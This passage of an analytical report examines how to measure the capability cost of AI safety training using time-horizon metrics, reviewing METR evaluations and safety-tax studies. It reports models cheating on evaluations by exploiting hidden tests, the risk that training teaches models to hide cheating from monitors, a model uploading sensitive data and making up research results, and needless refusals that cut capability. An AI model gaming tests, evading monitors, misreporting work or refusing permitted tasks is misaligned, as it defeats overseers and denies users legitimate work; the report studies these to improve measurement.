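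The developer can then use the fitted curve to calculate horizon ratios at both 50 and 80 percent and publish them beside the success rates. Nguyen and Fithian recommend something similar for comparing AI systems in general. They plot each system's whole curve of success against human time, so a reader can find the horizon at any threshold, and they call this a more complete summary than the 50 percent horizon alone.

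### A typical task or a random one

Even with a perfect fit, "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" could mean either that the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length, or that it has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task picked at random.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, called these the typical and the marginal horizon and argued that the difference between them is very large. He fitted METR's results with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In his fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

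At 50 percent, Moss's model gives the same horizon for random tasks as for tasks of average difficulty, because unusually easy tasks raise the average success rate as much as unusually hard ones lower it. At 80 percent the two horizons differ, because an easy task can add at most 20 points while a hard one can take away up to 80. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, and its curve for average tasks has a slope of 1. It succeeds on 46 percent of one-hour tasks that are 4.7 times harder by the model's measure, and on 95 percent of those that are 4.7 times easier. Its success rate on an equal mix of these hard and easy tasks is about 70 percent, so its 80 percent horizon for random tasks must be shorter than one hour.

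Moss concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported 15 minutes, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than a minute. He thought METR's method came close to measuring the typical horizon, but someone deciding whether to hand over a job needs the marginal one.

Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original study, replied under Moss's post that METR's method is closer to the marginal horizon. When METR fits its curve, the data near one hour include every run of every one-hour task, easy or hard, so the hard tasks have already lowered the curve. METR doesn't calculate which tasks are of average difficulty for their length, so it can't measure the typical horizon.

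Kwa also compared the numbers for the latest model in Moss's analysis at the time, which he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's typical horizon was around 110 minutes, METR's figure was 42 minutes, and Moss's marginal horizon was 5 minutes. Kwa couldn't tell why Moss's marginal horizon was so low. He expected that correcting for errors in the human times would lengthen METR's 80% horizon, because such errors make the curve too shallow.

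Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note on modelling assumptions, agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. Barry had used that definition in his own Bayesian model of the same kind of data. But his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were far shorter.

Barry suspected that the disagreement came from tasks that no person had completed under timed conditions. METR's staff estimated the length of those tasks, often inaccurately. Moss treated estimated and measured times alike, so errors in the estimates could look like real differences in difficulty. Barry handled the two groups separately and defined his horizons only for tasks with measured times. Moss replied that he had mostly used the data as given, and accepted that this could explain his shorter horizons.

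A rough calculation supports Kwa's suspicion that something else is also involved. If difficulty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a spread of 4.7 times, and every task has the same slope, the typical and marginal 80% horizons can differ by a factor of at most 3.7. Moss's figures of 110 and 5 minutes differ by a factor of 22. His model also gives each task its own slope. On a task with a very low slope, even a strong agent's chance of success stays fairly close to 50 percent, and a few such tasks could lower the average a lot.

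Moss withdrew his claim that METR measures the typical horizon, though he didn't see how a plain logistic could capture the full effect of differences in difficulty. He also thought any careful estimate from the public data would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. The claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long therefore looks weak, but his warning that they are very uncertain still holds. Nguyen and Fithian later defined the horizon at any success rate as Barry did, by averaging over tasks of a given length.

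Much of this disagreement cancels when measuring the cost of a restriction. If a restriction lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, it has the same effect as making every task, hard or easy, longer by the same factor. The typical and marginal horizons therefore shrink by the same percentage.

A developer has to divide the drop in log-odds by the slope that matches it. With a slope of 1 for tasks of average difficulty and a spread of 4.7 times, the curve for random tasks has a slope of only about 0.74. A drop of 0.12 in log-odds on each task shortens both horizons by 11 percent. Dividing that drop by 0.74 instead of 1 would wrongly give 15 percent. The lower slope is correct only for a drop in the log-odds of the average success rate, which would be about 0.09 here.

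The effect of a flat failure rate doesn't cancel, because it depends on how steep the curve is. With the same two slopes, a 5 percent failure rate shortens the typical 80% horizon by 25 percent and the marginal one by about 32 percent. The marginal figure is the relevant one for a developer whose customers bring jobs of unknown difficulty.

Errors in the human completion times could also affect the two thresholds differently. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in these times widens the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14 percent, but that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If this correction lengthened every horizon by the same factor, it would cancel in a horizon ratio. But if people fail more often on long tasks, it would increase the estimated times of long tasks more than those of short ones, and the gap between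 H50 and H80 would grow.

### Why nobody can yet fit a 99% horizon

Many jobs need far more than 80 percent reliability, so a developer might want to know how much a restriction shortens the 99% horizon. That horizon is extremely sensitive to small changes. In the running example, a flat failure rate of 0.5 percent would shorten H50 by 2 percent and H80 by 4 percent, but the 99% horizon by more than two thirds. A flat rate of 1 percent would leave no 99% horizon. If the slope fell from 0.60 to 0.55 and H50 stayed the same, the 99% horizon would halve.

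The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Extending the running example's curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR's fit with one slope for all models, applied to the results of Opus 4.6, gives about two minutes. The two fits use the same runs and the same S-shaped formula, and their 80 percent horizons differ by only about 25 minutes.

The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. The Weibull curve fits the existing data about as well as METR's logistic, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

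The curves agree where there are plenty of informative results and disagree at the extremes, where an agent almost always passes or almost always fails. To decide between them, researchers would need to measure failure rates of around 1 percent directly. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is consistent with a simple calculation. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent would pass 300 independent tasks in a row slightly less than 5 percent of the time, so an unbroken run of 300 passes is reasonable evidence that an agent's true success rate is above 99 percent.

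Running one task 300 times wouldn't be enough, because the agent might pass it every time and still fail on a kind of task the test never included. The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR notes that short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times are harder to get for them.

Comparing two versions of a model would take even more tasks. Suppose a restriction adds a flat failure rate of 0.5 percent, and the developer runs both versions once on each task. Even if the unrestricted version never fails a task that the restricted version completes, the restricted version must fail at least six tasks that the unrestricted version completes before a standard sign test shows a significant difference at the 5 percent level. Finding six would take about 1,200 tasks on average, more than five times the size of METR's suite before the November update.

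## What counts as success when training changes the agent's conduct

Every horizon depends on which runs count as passes. Deciding this is usually easy, because a program checks the result. It becomes harder when safety training changes what an agent is willing to do as well as what it can do. The agent might stop exploiting flaws in the test, refuse a task, or wait for permission when nobody is available to give it. Any of these can turn a pass into a failure without the agent losing any skill, so the measured capability cost depends on the scoring rule.

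### One model, three horizons

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release, cheating made the model hard to measure. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs Sol obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in one task it found hidden material that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent software.

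METR's standard rule, called the strict rule here, counts a cheating run as a failure. A lenient rule would count it as a success, and another option is to drop the run. METR calculated Sol's H50 in all three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | H50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (strict) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success (lenient) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

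Dropping the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The two larger estimates are also far above 16 hours, the length beyond which METR considers its task suite unreliable.

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. From the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, it concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

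### What removing the cheating would appear to cost

These estimates show how far apart two measurements of the same restriction could be. METR did not test a version of Sol trained not to cheat, so the following comparison is an inference. Suppose training removed all the cheating, turned none of the cheating runs into honest successes, and changed nothing else. Those runs would become ordinary failures, and H50 would be 11.3 hours under every rule.

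| Scoring rule | H50 before training | H50 after training | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 11.3 hours | 11.3 hours | None |
| Cheating runs dropped | 71 hours | 11.3 hours | A factor of about 6 |
| Lenient | Over 270 hours | 11.3 hours | A factor of about 24 or more |

Under the lenient rule, the training would seem to have cut the model's horizon by about 96 percent, even though the model would do as much honest work as before. Dropping the runs in which the model cheated would make the comparison unequal, because the untrained model would skip the tasks on which it cheated, while the trained model would have to attempt them and fail.

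The strict rule is the better basis for measuring a capability cost. Finding a hidden answer doesn't show that an agent could do the days of work the task represents, and a customer who wanted that work gets nothing useful. The lenient rule has some merit, because finding a flaw in a test can take considerable skill.

The strict horizon may understate what the model could do before safety training, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. If training makes the agent attempt those tasks honestly and it solves some, its strict horizon will rise. Users would benefit from that gain even if the model had learned no new skill.

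A few cheating runs can change H50 substantially. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs. Counting them as failures instead of successes cut H50 from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Under the lenient rule, which counts cheating as success, training that only removed those 14 false successes would appear to reduce H50 by 28 percent.

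The evidence for a similar gap in GPT-5.4 is weaker. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports 5.7 hours under the strict rule and about 13 under the lenient one. The article is AI-generated, takes its figures from an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can work on its own. METR records adding GPT-5.4 to its tracker on 10 April 2026, but that entry includes neither figure.

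### Cheating that nobody detects

The strict rule works only if the evaluators find the cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff read them and confirmed cheating in 14. The same monitor had caught 95 percent of known cheating by other models, but nobody can calculate its success rate on kinds of cheating that are still unknown.

Undetected cheating counts as success even under the strict rule, which is a particular problem for measuring safety training because training against cheating might teach a model to hide it. METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection, and ordinary testing before release can't rule this out. If training had taught Sol to conceal all its cheating, its strict H50 would have risen from 11.3 hours to over 270, and the training would have looked like a huge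 improvement in capability. A developer who finds that a restriction lengthened the horizon should read the newly successful runs before accepting the result.

METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so both versions of a model need identical instructions. Better tasks reduce cheating, and some of the tasks METR changed or removed in its January 2026 update had been easy to cheat on.

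### Refusals, questions and unfinished jobs

Other changes in conduct mostly lower the score. In its tests, METR counts a run as a failure whether it ends in a refusal, an unanswered question or a wrong answer. These failures have different causes, and only some reflect a loss of capability.

A needless refusal counts as a capability cost because the user doesn't get the work, even though the model may still have the skill. Refusing harmful requests is the intended effect of the training, so a suite for measuring capability costs should leave those requests out.

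Cybersecurity tasks fall between the two. A developer may want an agent to refuse to break into computers, yet METR's suite includes security contests that require it to do so. These contests can also cluster at particular task lengths, as they did among the two-to-four-hour tasks that pulled down Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve. Refusing them could therefore change the slope as well as the horizon. The developer should decide before testing which refusals it wants, and fit both versions' curves with and without those tasks.

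When an agent stops to ask permission and no human is there to answer, the resulting drop in measured performance is mostly due to the test's design. In ordinary use, someone might reply within a minute and the agent would carry on. In the running example, if the agent asked a question and got no answer in 10 percent of runs of every length, the 12-hour H50 would fall by 31 percent, to about 8 hours 16 minutes. If a reply always let the agent continue as well as before, there would be no loss.

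A developer could test this by sending a fixed reply whenever an agent asks a question, such as "Nobody is available. Continue if your instructions allow it." Both versions of the agent should get the same reply, and it shouldn't hint at the solution. Automatic messages can still affect results. METR found that some models' scores rose near the end of their token budget because the software reminded them to submit their work.

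The score without replies is still the right one for a customer who leaves agents running overnight. Replying takes people's time, so the developer should report how often each version asks questions. The developer may want the agent to ask before deleting a customer's files, but asking before opening every file burdens the people supervising it.

Faulty tasks can exaggerate the loss from asking questions. METR identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools its agent lacked. Leaving them out lengthened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's H50 by 28 percent, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's H50 rose by about the same percentage, so the ratio between the two models' H50s hardly changed. The faults might affect the ratio between two versions of one model if one version guesses what an ambiguous task means and the other stops to ask.

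Giving up early is a capability cost only if the agent would have succeeded by continuing. If it would have failed anyway, an honest report that it can't finish leaves its time horizon unchanged and saves the user time, which is an intended effect of the training. A developer could tell these cases apart by restarting abandoned runs where the agent stopped and telling it to continue. The unrestricted model's success rate on the same tasks is easier to obtain but probably overstates the loss, because agents are more likely to give up on runs that are already going badly.

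Pass-or-fail scoring also gives no credit for unfinished work, even when it is valuable. METR asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to write a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, which would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts, although one got notably further than GPT-5 had. An agent that hands over unfinished work and accurately reports what is missing gets the same score as one that falsely claims to have finished.

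An agent that finishes by a slower, permitted route costs more to run, but its time horizon falls only if the detour pushes it past the test's limits. Such a failure should be attributed to the test's design unless customers would impose a similar limit. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million, so a moderately longer route would probably rarely have caused a failure on that suite, though it could do so more often under tighter limits.

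### Scoring completion and safety together

METR's strict rule requires an agent to solve the task without cheating. A developer can extend this to other conditions, such as not exposing passwords or not following instructions planted on a web page. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define such a score for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard:

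r = r_c × r_s

The term r_c measures how fully the final result meets the task's requirements, from 0 to 1. The safety term r_s is 0 if the agent triggers a forbidden event at any step and 1 otherwise. The agent gets full credit only if it meets all the requirements without triggering a forbidden event.

In one type of task, the browser opens on an imitation of an official website. The agent can type the real address into the address bar and do the job there, which Kang and colleagues call safe continuation. If it clicks or types on the fake page, r_s becomes 0. The software checks for violations after every step, because an agent could trigger a hazard and then undo its effects, leaving no sign in the final result.

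Kang and colleagues create these tasks by adding a hazard to an ordinary task while keeping the user's goal and the test of completion the same. They also leave a safe way to finish, so refusing earns no credit. They handle requests with harmful goals separately, since refusal is the right response to those.

Testing a model on two versions of each task, one with a hazard and one without, would help a developer measure the effect of a restriction. If the restricted model does worse than the unrestricted model on the version without a hazard, the loss is a capability cost. If it completes fewer of the tasks with a hazard, some of the lost completions may be ones that the unrestricted model reached unsafely, and losing those is the intended effect.

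A restriction can shorten the agent's horizon when only completion counts but lengthen it on the combined score, which also requires safety. As an illustration, suppose the unrestricted agent in the running example breaks a safety condition in a fifth of its otherwise successful runs, whatever their length. Its H50 is 12 hours on completion alone but about 5 hours 7 minutes on the combined score. Now suppose a restriction removes every violation but lowers the log-odds of completion by 0.12. H50 is then 9 hours 49 minutes on both scores, which is 18 percent shorter than before on completion alone and nearly twice as long on the combined score.

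To calculate horizons from the combined score, a developer would have to mark each run as a pass or a failure, for example by passing only runs where both terms equal 1. The human completion times should come from people who follow the same safety conditions, because the permitted route may take them longer too.

Multiplying the completion and violation terms hides the reason for a low score. An agent that refuses a harmless job gets zero, and so does one that finishes the job but leaks a password. Most users would consider the leak much worse, so the developer should also publish completion and violations separately.

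Separate safety tests can also make a loss of capability look like better safety. Kang and colleagues evaluated their own models on the OS-BLIND benchmark by attack-avoidance rate, the percentage of runs in which the agent doesn't complete a harmful action. They point out that this rate doesn't distinguish safe continuation from refusal or accidental failure. An agent too weak to do anything would score 100 percent.

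They combine this rate with ordinary task success by taking the harmonic mean, 2CA / (C + A), where C is the task success rate and A is the attack-avoidance rate. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance, so an agent that does nothing scores zero however many attacks it avoids. But it can't measure capability cost, because it treats the two rates as interchangeable. An agent with 60 percent task success and 40 percent avoidance scores 48 percent, the same as an agent with 40 percent task success and 60 percent avoidance, even though the second agent completes a third fewer tasks.

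### Reporting more than one cost

A developer should publish the horizon ratio under at least two definitions of success, one that counts every completed task and one that counts only tasks completed within the rules. The second ratio is the better headline figure because it measures work that users can accept. The gap between the two shows how much of the apparent loss comes from fewer cheats and unsafe shortcuts. If the training makes the agent ask questions, the developer should also report the ratio when those questions are answered. A count of how many runs ended in refusal, a question, giving up or a time limit would let readers apply a different definition.

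Rare violations should be reported separately because they hardly affect a horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports OpenAI's estimate that, in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from its employees' work, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Examples include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. If the agent in the running example spoiled one in 400 otherwise successful runs this way, counting those runs as failures would shorten its H50 by less than 1 percent.

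## What safety training has been found to cost agents

The published effects of safety training range from a loss of 47 percentage points on a test of tool use to a gain of four points on a test of computer use. Much of the difference seems to come from the training examples. Training a model to refuse has tended to lower scores more than showing it how to finish a job safely. None of these studies measured a time horizon, so converting their benchmark scores into task lengths requires assumptions.

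### The missing pair of horizons

In June 2026, METR had access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which OpenAI provided for METR's evaluation. METR could have made a paired measurement, but its post reports no comparison between the two versions and doesn't explain what OpenAI had removed. If OpenAI removed only filters that run outside the model, a comparison would measure the effect of those filters rather than the effect of safety training.

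No other published study appears to report horizons for the same agent with and without a safety-training step. Both versions of Sol already exist, so running them on the same tasks would require no new training. The evaluators would have to score cheating the same way for both, because Sol's horizon depends heavily on how cheating is scored.

### Refusals that taught a model to stop thinking

Some of the largest measured losses in capability come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, and compared two sets of responses. The SafeChain responses include long reasoning about the request before the answer. In the DirectRefusal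 responses, the entire chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!"

They then tested each version on a mathematics competition (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
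|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it was built from. A likely explanation is that the model learned to think briefly about everything, because all 1,000 training examples contained a six-word thought. Huang and colleagues didn't train a control version on harmless questions with equally short thoughts, so they couldn't separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of the short thoughts.

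SafeChain lowered the first model's score by 7 points and halved its harmful answers. SafeChain's results on two other reasoning models were less consistent. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it lowered the GPQA score by 1 point and cut harmful answers from 51 to 42 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop in score was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the distilled model's own style of reasoning. On the third model, LIMO, the GPQA score fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

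These results conflict with SafeChain, which found that training on its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They caution that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the safety stage of R1.

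### A large loss in a small tool-using agent

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) reports the steepest published drop for agents. After safety fine-tuning, the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 64 to 17 percent on the multi-turn part of BFCL, which has 200 tasks that each take several actions in sequence in a simulated environment. On API-Bank, which has 207 tasks that test whether the model makes the right tool calls, it fell from 85.6 to 64.8 percent.

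The step formula for accumulating errors could explain why these two drops differ. If safety training adds the same chance of failure to every step, agents keep a smaller share of their original success rate on tasks with more steps. They kept about 76 percent of it on API-Bank and 27 percent on BFCL. The same added chance of failure per step would produce both figures if BFCL tasks took nearly five times as many steps as API-Bank tasks. That would be only weak evidence that safety training reduces success more on longer tasks, because the two benchmarks also differ in subject and scoring.

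Sun and colleagues also tested an alternative to training, in which agents complete ordinary tasks before receiving a harmful request. After 20 such tasks, Qwen3-4B acted safely on 72.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 44.1 percent at the start of a session. The other six models improved by 9 to 52 points. Sun and colleagues report that agents kept their full ability on BFCL and API-Bank after this warm-up. A developer therefore has reason to check what such a measure would achieve before accepting a capability loss from training.

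### What the safety examples teach

Kang and colleagues' study of computer-use agents is better suited to separating the effects of different safety examples, because they trained every version of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for the same number of steps. The full training set contained 2,199 records of ordinary tasks completed successfully, 460 of tasks completed safely despite a hazard, and 81 refusals. The table gives success on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop jobs, and the attack avoidance rate on OS-BLIND.

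| Training examples | OSWorld success | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks + hazards handled safely | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks + refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks + more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The full set of training examples greatly improved safety with no visible loss of capability. Replacing the examples of safely handled hazards with more refusals lowered OSWorld success by 6.5 points and left attack avoidance about the same. The extra refusals therefore appear to have reduced capability without improving safety.

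The 81 refusals lowered success by half a point when added to ordinary tasks alone, and by 3.5 points when added to ordinary tasks and safely handled hazards. Differences this small may be due to chance, because a single score near 50 percent on a few hundred tasks has a standard error of two or three points. The study's table gives no margins of error. Confirming even the 6.5-point drop would take repeated training runs.

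Kang and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning on 961 ordinary tasks, which could have erased the safety behaviour. OSWorld success rose to 54.2 percent while attack avoidance fell from 66.3 to 64.3 percent, so the agent kept nearly all of its safety gain. However, they do not report how the version trained only on ordinary tasks performs after the same reinforcement learning, and it might have reached 54 percent or 60 percent. The final capability cost of the safety examples is therefore unknown, although the cost before reinforcement learning was close to zero.

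*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar persistence in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model scores agents for safety and helpfulness. After safety training, further training for helpfulness preserved 84 percent of the safety gains. It also raised helpfulness only slightly, so developers can't rely on later training to recover any helpfulness lost during safety training.

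### Costs of zero or less

Some safety methods leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's pretraining data had a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method called ABS-Align on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense rose or fell by less than four points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, all four models gained between 9 and 14 points.

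Whether ABS-Align improves capability on average depends on whether TruthfulQA counts as a capability test. The averages below are calculated from the published changes, in percentage points.

| Model | Average change, all five tests | Average change without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | +3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +2.1 | −0.3 |

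Every model seems to have benefited from safety training when TruthfulQA is included, but three of the four lost a little when it is left out. The second column, which leaves it out, is the fairer measure of capability loss because truthfulness is close to what the training was meant to improve.

The same ambiguity appeared with InstructGPT, which scored lower on some benchmarks but was much more useful to most people. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, human raters on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By that measure, alignment training greatly improved the model.

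Some definitions rule out negative costs. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and sets it to zero if performance rises. Averaging such figures would make noise look like a cost. If a model gained three points on one benchmark and lost three on another by chance, the average tax would be 1.5 points, although the average change was zero. A developer should keep the sign of every change, including implausible gains.

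### Turning published drops into horizon ratios

Converting a score into a horizon ratio requires the slope of success against the time humans take on the same tasks, which none of these studies reports. The table therefore uses two assumed slopes, 0.6 from the running example and a steeper slope of 1. It compares each computer-use agent with the version trained only on ordinary tasks. The horizon changes are calculated from the published scores, not measured.

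| Comparison | Success before and after | Change in log-odds | Horizon change, slope 0.6 | Horizon change, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, more refusals | 49.0% to 43.2% | −0.23 | −32% | −21% |
| Computer use, refusals | 49.0% to 48.5% | −0.02 | −4% | −2% |
| Computer use, all three kinds | 49.0% to 49.7% | +0.03 | +5% | +3% |
| Computer use, hazards handled safely | 49.0% to 53.2% | +0.17 | +32% | +18% |
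| Tool use, API-Bank | 85.6% to 64.8% | −1.17 | −86% | −69% |
| Tool use, BFCL | 64.0% to 17.0% | −2.16 | −97% | −88% |

The range between these two slopes is probably too narrow. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.13 for computer and mathematical jobs, which would put the loss from extra refusals at 84 percent. Chance adds more uncertainty, because a three-point error in one OSWorld score corresponds to about 18 percent of the horizon at a slope of 0.6. That is larger than two of the four computer-use effects in the table.

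The API-Bank and BFCL rows also contradict the formula's assumption that safety training lowers the log-odds equally on every task. Both rows describe the same model and the same training, so the two changes in log-odds should match, but the change on BFCL is almost twice the change on API-Bank. At a slope of 0.6, the model would keep 14 percent of its horizon according to API-Bank but less than 3 percent according to BFCL. The conversion supports the conclusion that the loss was severe, but neither percentage is reliable enough to quote as the size of the loss.

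A conversion would mean even less for the exam questions that Huang and colleagues used. The researchers give no human times for the questions, so there is no curve of success against length from which to read a horizon. GPQA is also a four-option multiple-choice test, so a model that knows nothing would still score about 25 percent. After correcting for guesses, a score of 58.6 percent corresponds to knowing about 45 percent of the answers, and a score of 35.4 percent to knowing about 14 percent. The ordinary log-odds formula ignores guessing and would understate that loss.

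### Borrowing human times from model results

If a benchmark has no human completion times, a developer could estimate them with BRIDGE, a method from Liu and colleagues. The developer would need results from many models on both that benchmark and METR's timed tasks. BRIDGE measures model ability and task difficulty on the same scale.

Liu and colleagues checked the estimates against Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests with recorded human solving times. The predicted time was between half and double the actual time for 92 percent of the tasks, but the predictions explained only 45 percent of the variation between tasks, compared with 81 percent on the METR tasks used for calibration. The check also left out every task that no model had solved, because BRIDGE can't place them reliably. Those tasks are often the ones needed to find where a strong agent's horizon ends.

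If the estimated times were all off by the same factor, the error would cancel in the horizon ratio, but an error in how fast human time grows with difficulty would not. On METR's tasks, each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. If that factor were 3 on a new benchmark, a horizon loss estimated at 18 percent would actually be about 24 percent.

BRIDGE also introduces a subtler bias, because it predicts a task's time from its difficulty, while a horizon depends on the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Time and difficulty aren't perfectly correlated, so predicting difficulty from time gives a different conversion between ability and task length. BRIDGE's fit explains 81 percent of the variation, so under this conversion one unit of ability corresponds to about 2.74 times as much task length, not 2.26. An agent that lost half a unit of ability would lose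 40 percent of its horizon under this conversion and 33 percent under BRIDGE's.

Slopes from BRIDGE also can't replace METR's. Liu and colleagues report a steepness on METR's tasks equivalent to a beta of about 4.8 (calculated from their figures), several times the slope of METR's own curves. BRIDGE treats tasks as equally long when they are equally hard for models, which removes most of the variation that makes METR's curves shallow. At that slope, a fall in success rate from 50 to 47 percent would shorten the horizon by only 2 or 3 percent, compared with 18 percent in the running example.

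The horizon also varies by benchmark at the 80% threshold. Liu and colleagues estimate that the best models of late 2025 had an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes on GDPval, which consists of professional office tasks, and 1.1 hours on MLE-bench, which consists of machine learning competitions. BRIDGE could make it easier to picture how much safety training lowers performance on BFCL or OSWorld, but the result would be a rough estimate that depends on the assumptions above.

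### From small models to large ones

The recent studies whose scores are reported above used models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to train these several times, but a laboratory wants to know the loss in capability for a far larger model. Older evidence suggests that the loss shrinks as models get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that training on human feedback lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Another early study found a loss on one language benchmark that didn't depend on model size. Size alone doesn't prevent a loss, since DirectRefusal lowered the score of a model with 32 billion parameters by 31 points.

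*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why the capability lost to safety training might change with model size. It assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space, that safety training shifts the model's internal state along a safety direction, and that each capability has its own direction. The tax rate for a capability is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction. The rate is 0.25 at 60 degrees and zero at a right angle, where training can improve safety without affecting the capability.

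The theory divides the total tax rate into a fixed part and a part that shrinks as models grow:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The term τ₀ comes from capabilities that actually share something with safety. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation may draw on the same skills. m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart, and d is the number of dimensions. With 400 such capabilities, going from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions would cut m′/d from about 0.10 to 0.05. If m′ grew as fast as d, m′/d wouldn't shrink at all.

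Young predicts that the tax on arithmetic and translation will fade as models get larger, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off above zero. Nobody appears to have tested this. Young proposes measuring the angles before safety training and checking whether they predict which capabilities suffer most, but leaves the experiment to future work. The theory fits several earlier findings, but Young does not count them as evidence because many other theories would fit them too. The theory assumes that the shifts are small and that unrelated capabilities point in random directions.

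Another weakness of the tax rate is that it can indicate how strongly a capability will change, but not whether it will get better or worse. The rate is a squared cosine, so it is the same whether the safety direction points with a capability or against it. In Young's formula, an angle of zero makes safety and capability rise together, which is the opposite of a tax. This matters to developers because many of the measured changes are gains.

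Canale has measured how much training effort real models need to reach a fixed safety target, but not how much capability they lose in the process. For small classifiers under attack, the required computing power grew as model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes and close to zero for correcting false answers. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

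The pilot also found that the exponents rose towards 1 among the larger models, so a line fitted to the small models would have predicted too little effort for the large ones. Canale proves that this happens whenever a total is the sum of several parts that grow at different rates. Suppose one part grows as the square root of size, starting at 1, and another grows as size to the power of 1.5, starting at 0.01. Over a tenfold increase in size, the total appears to grow with an exponent of 0.54. Extended to a thousandfold increase, that trend predicts a total of about 41, but the true total is about 348.

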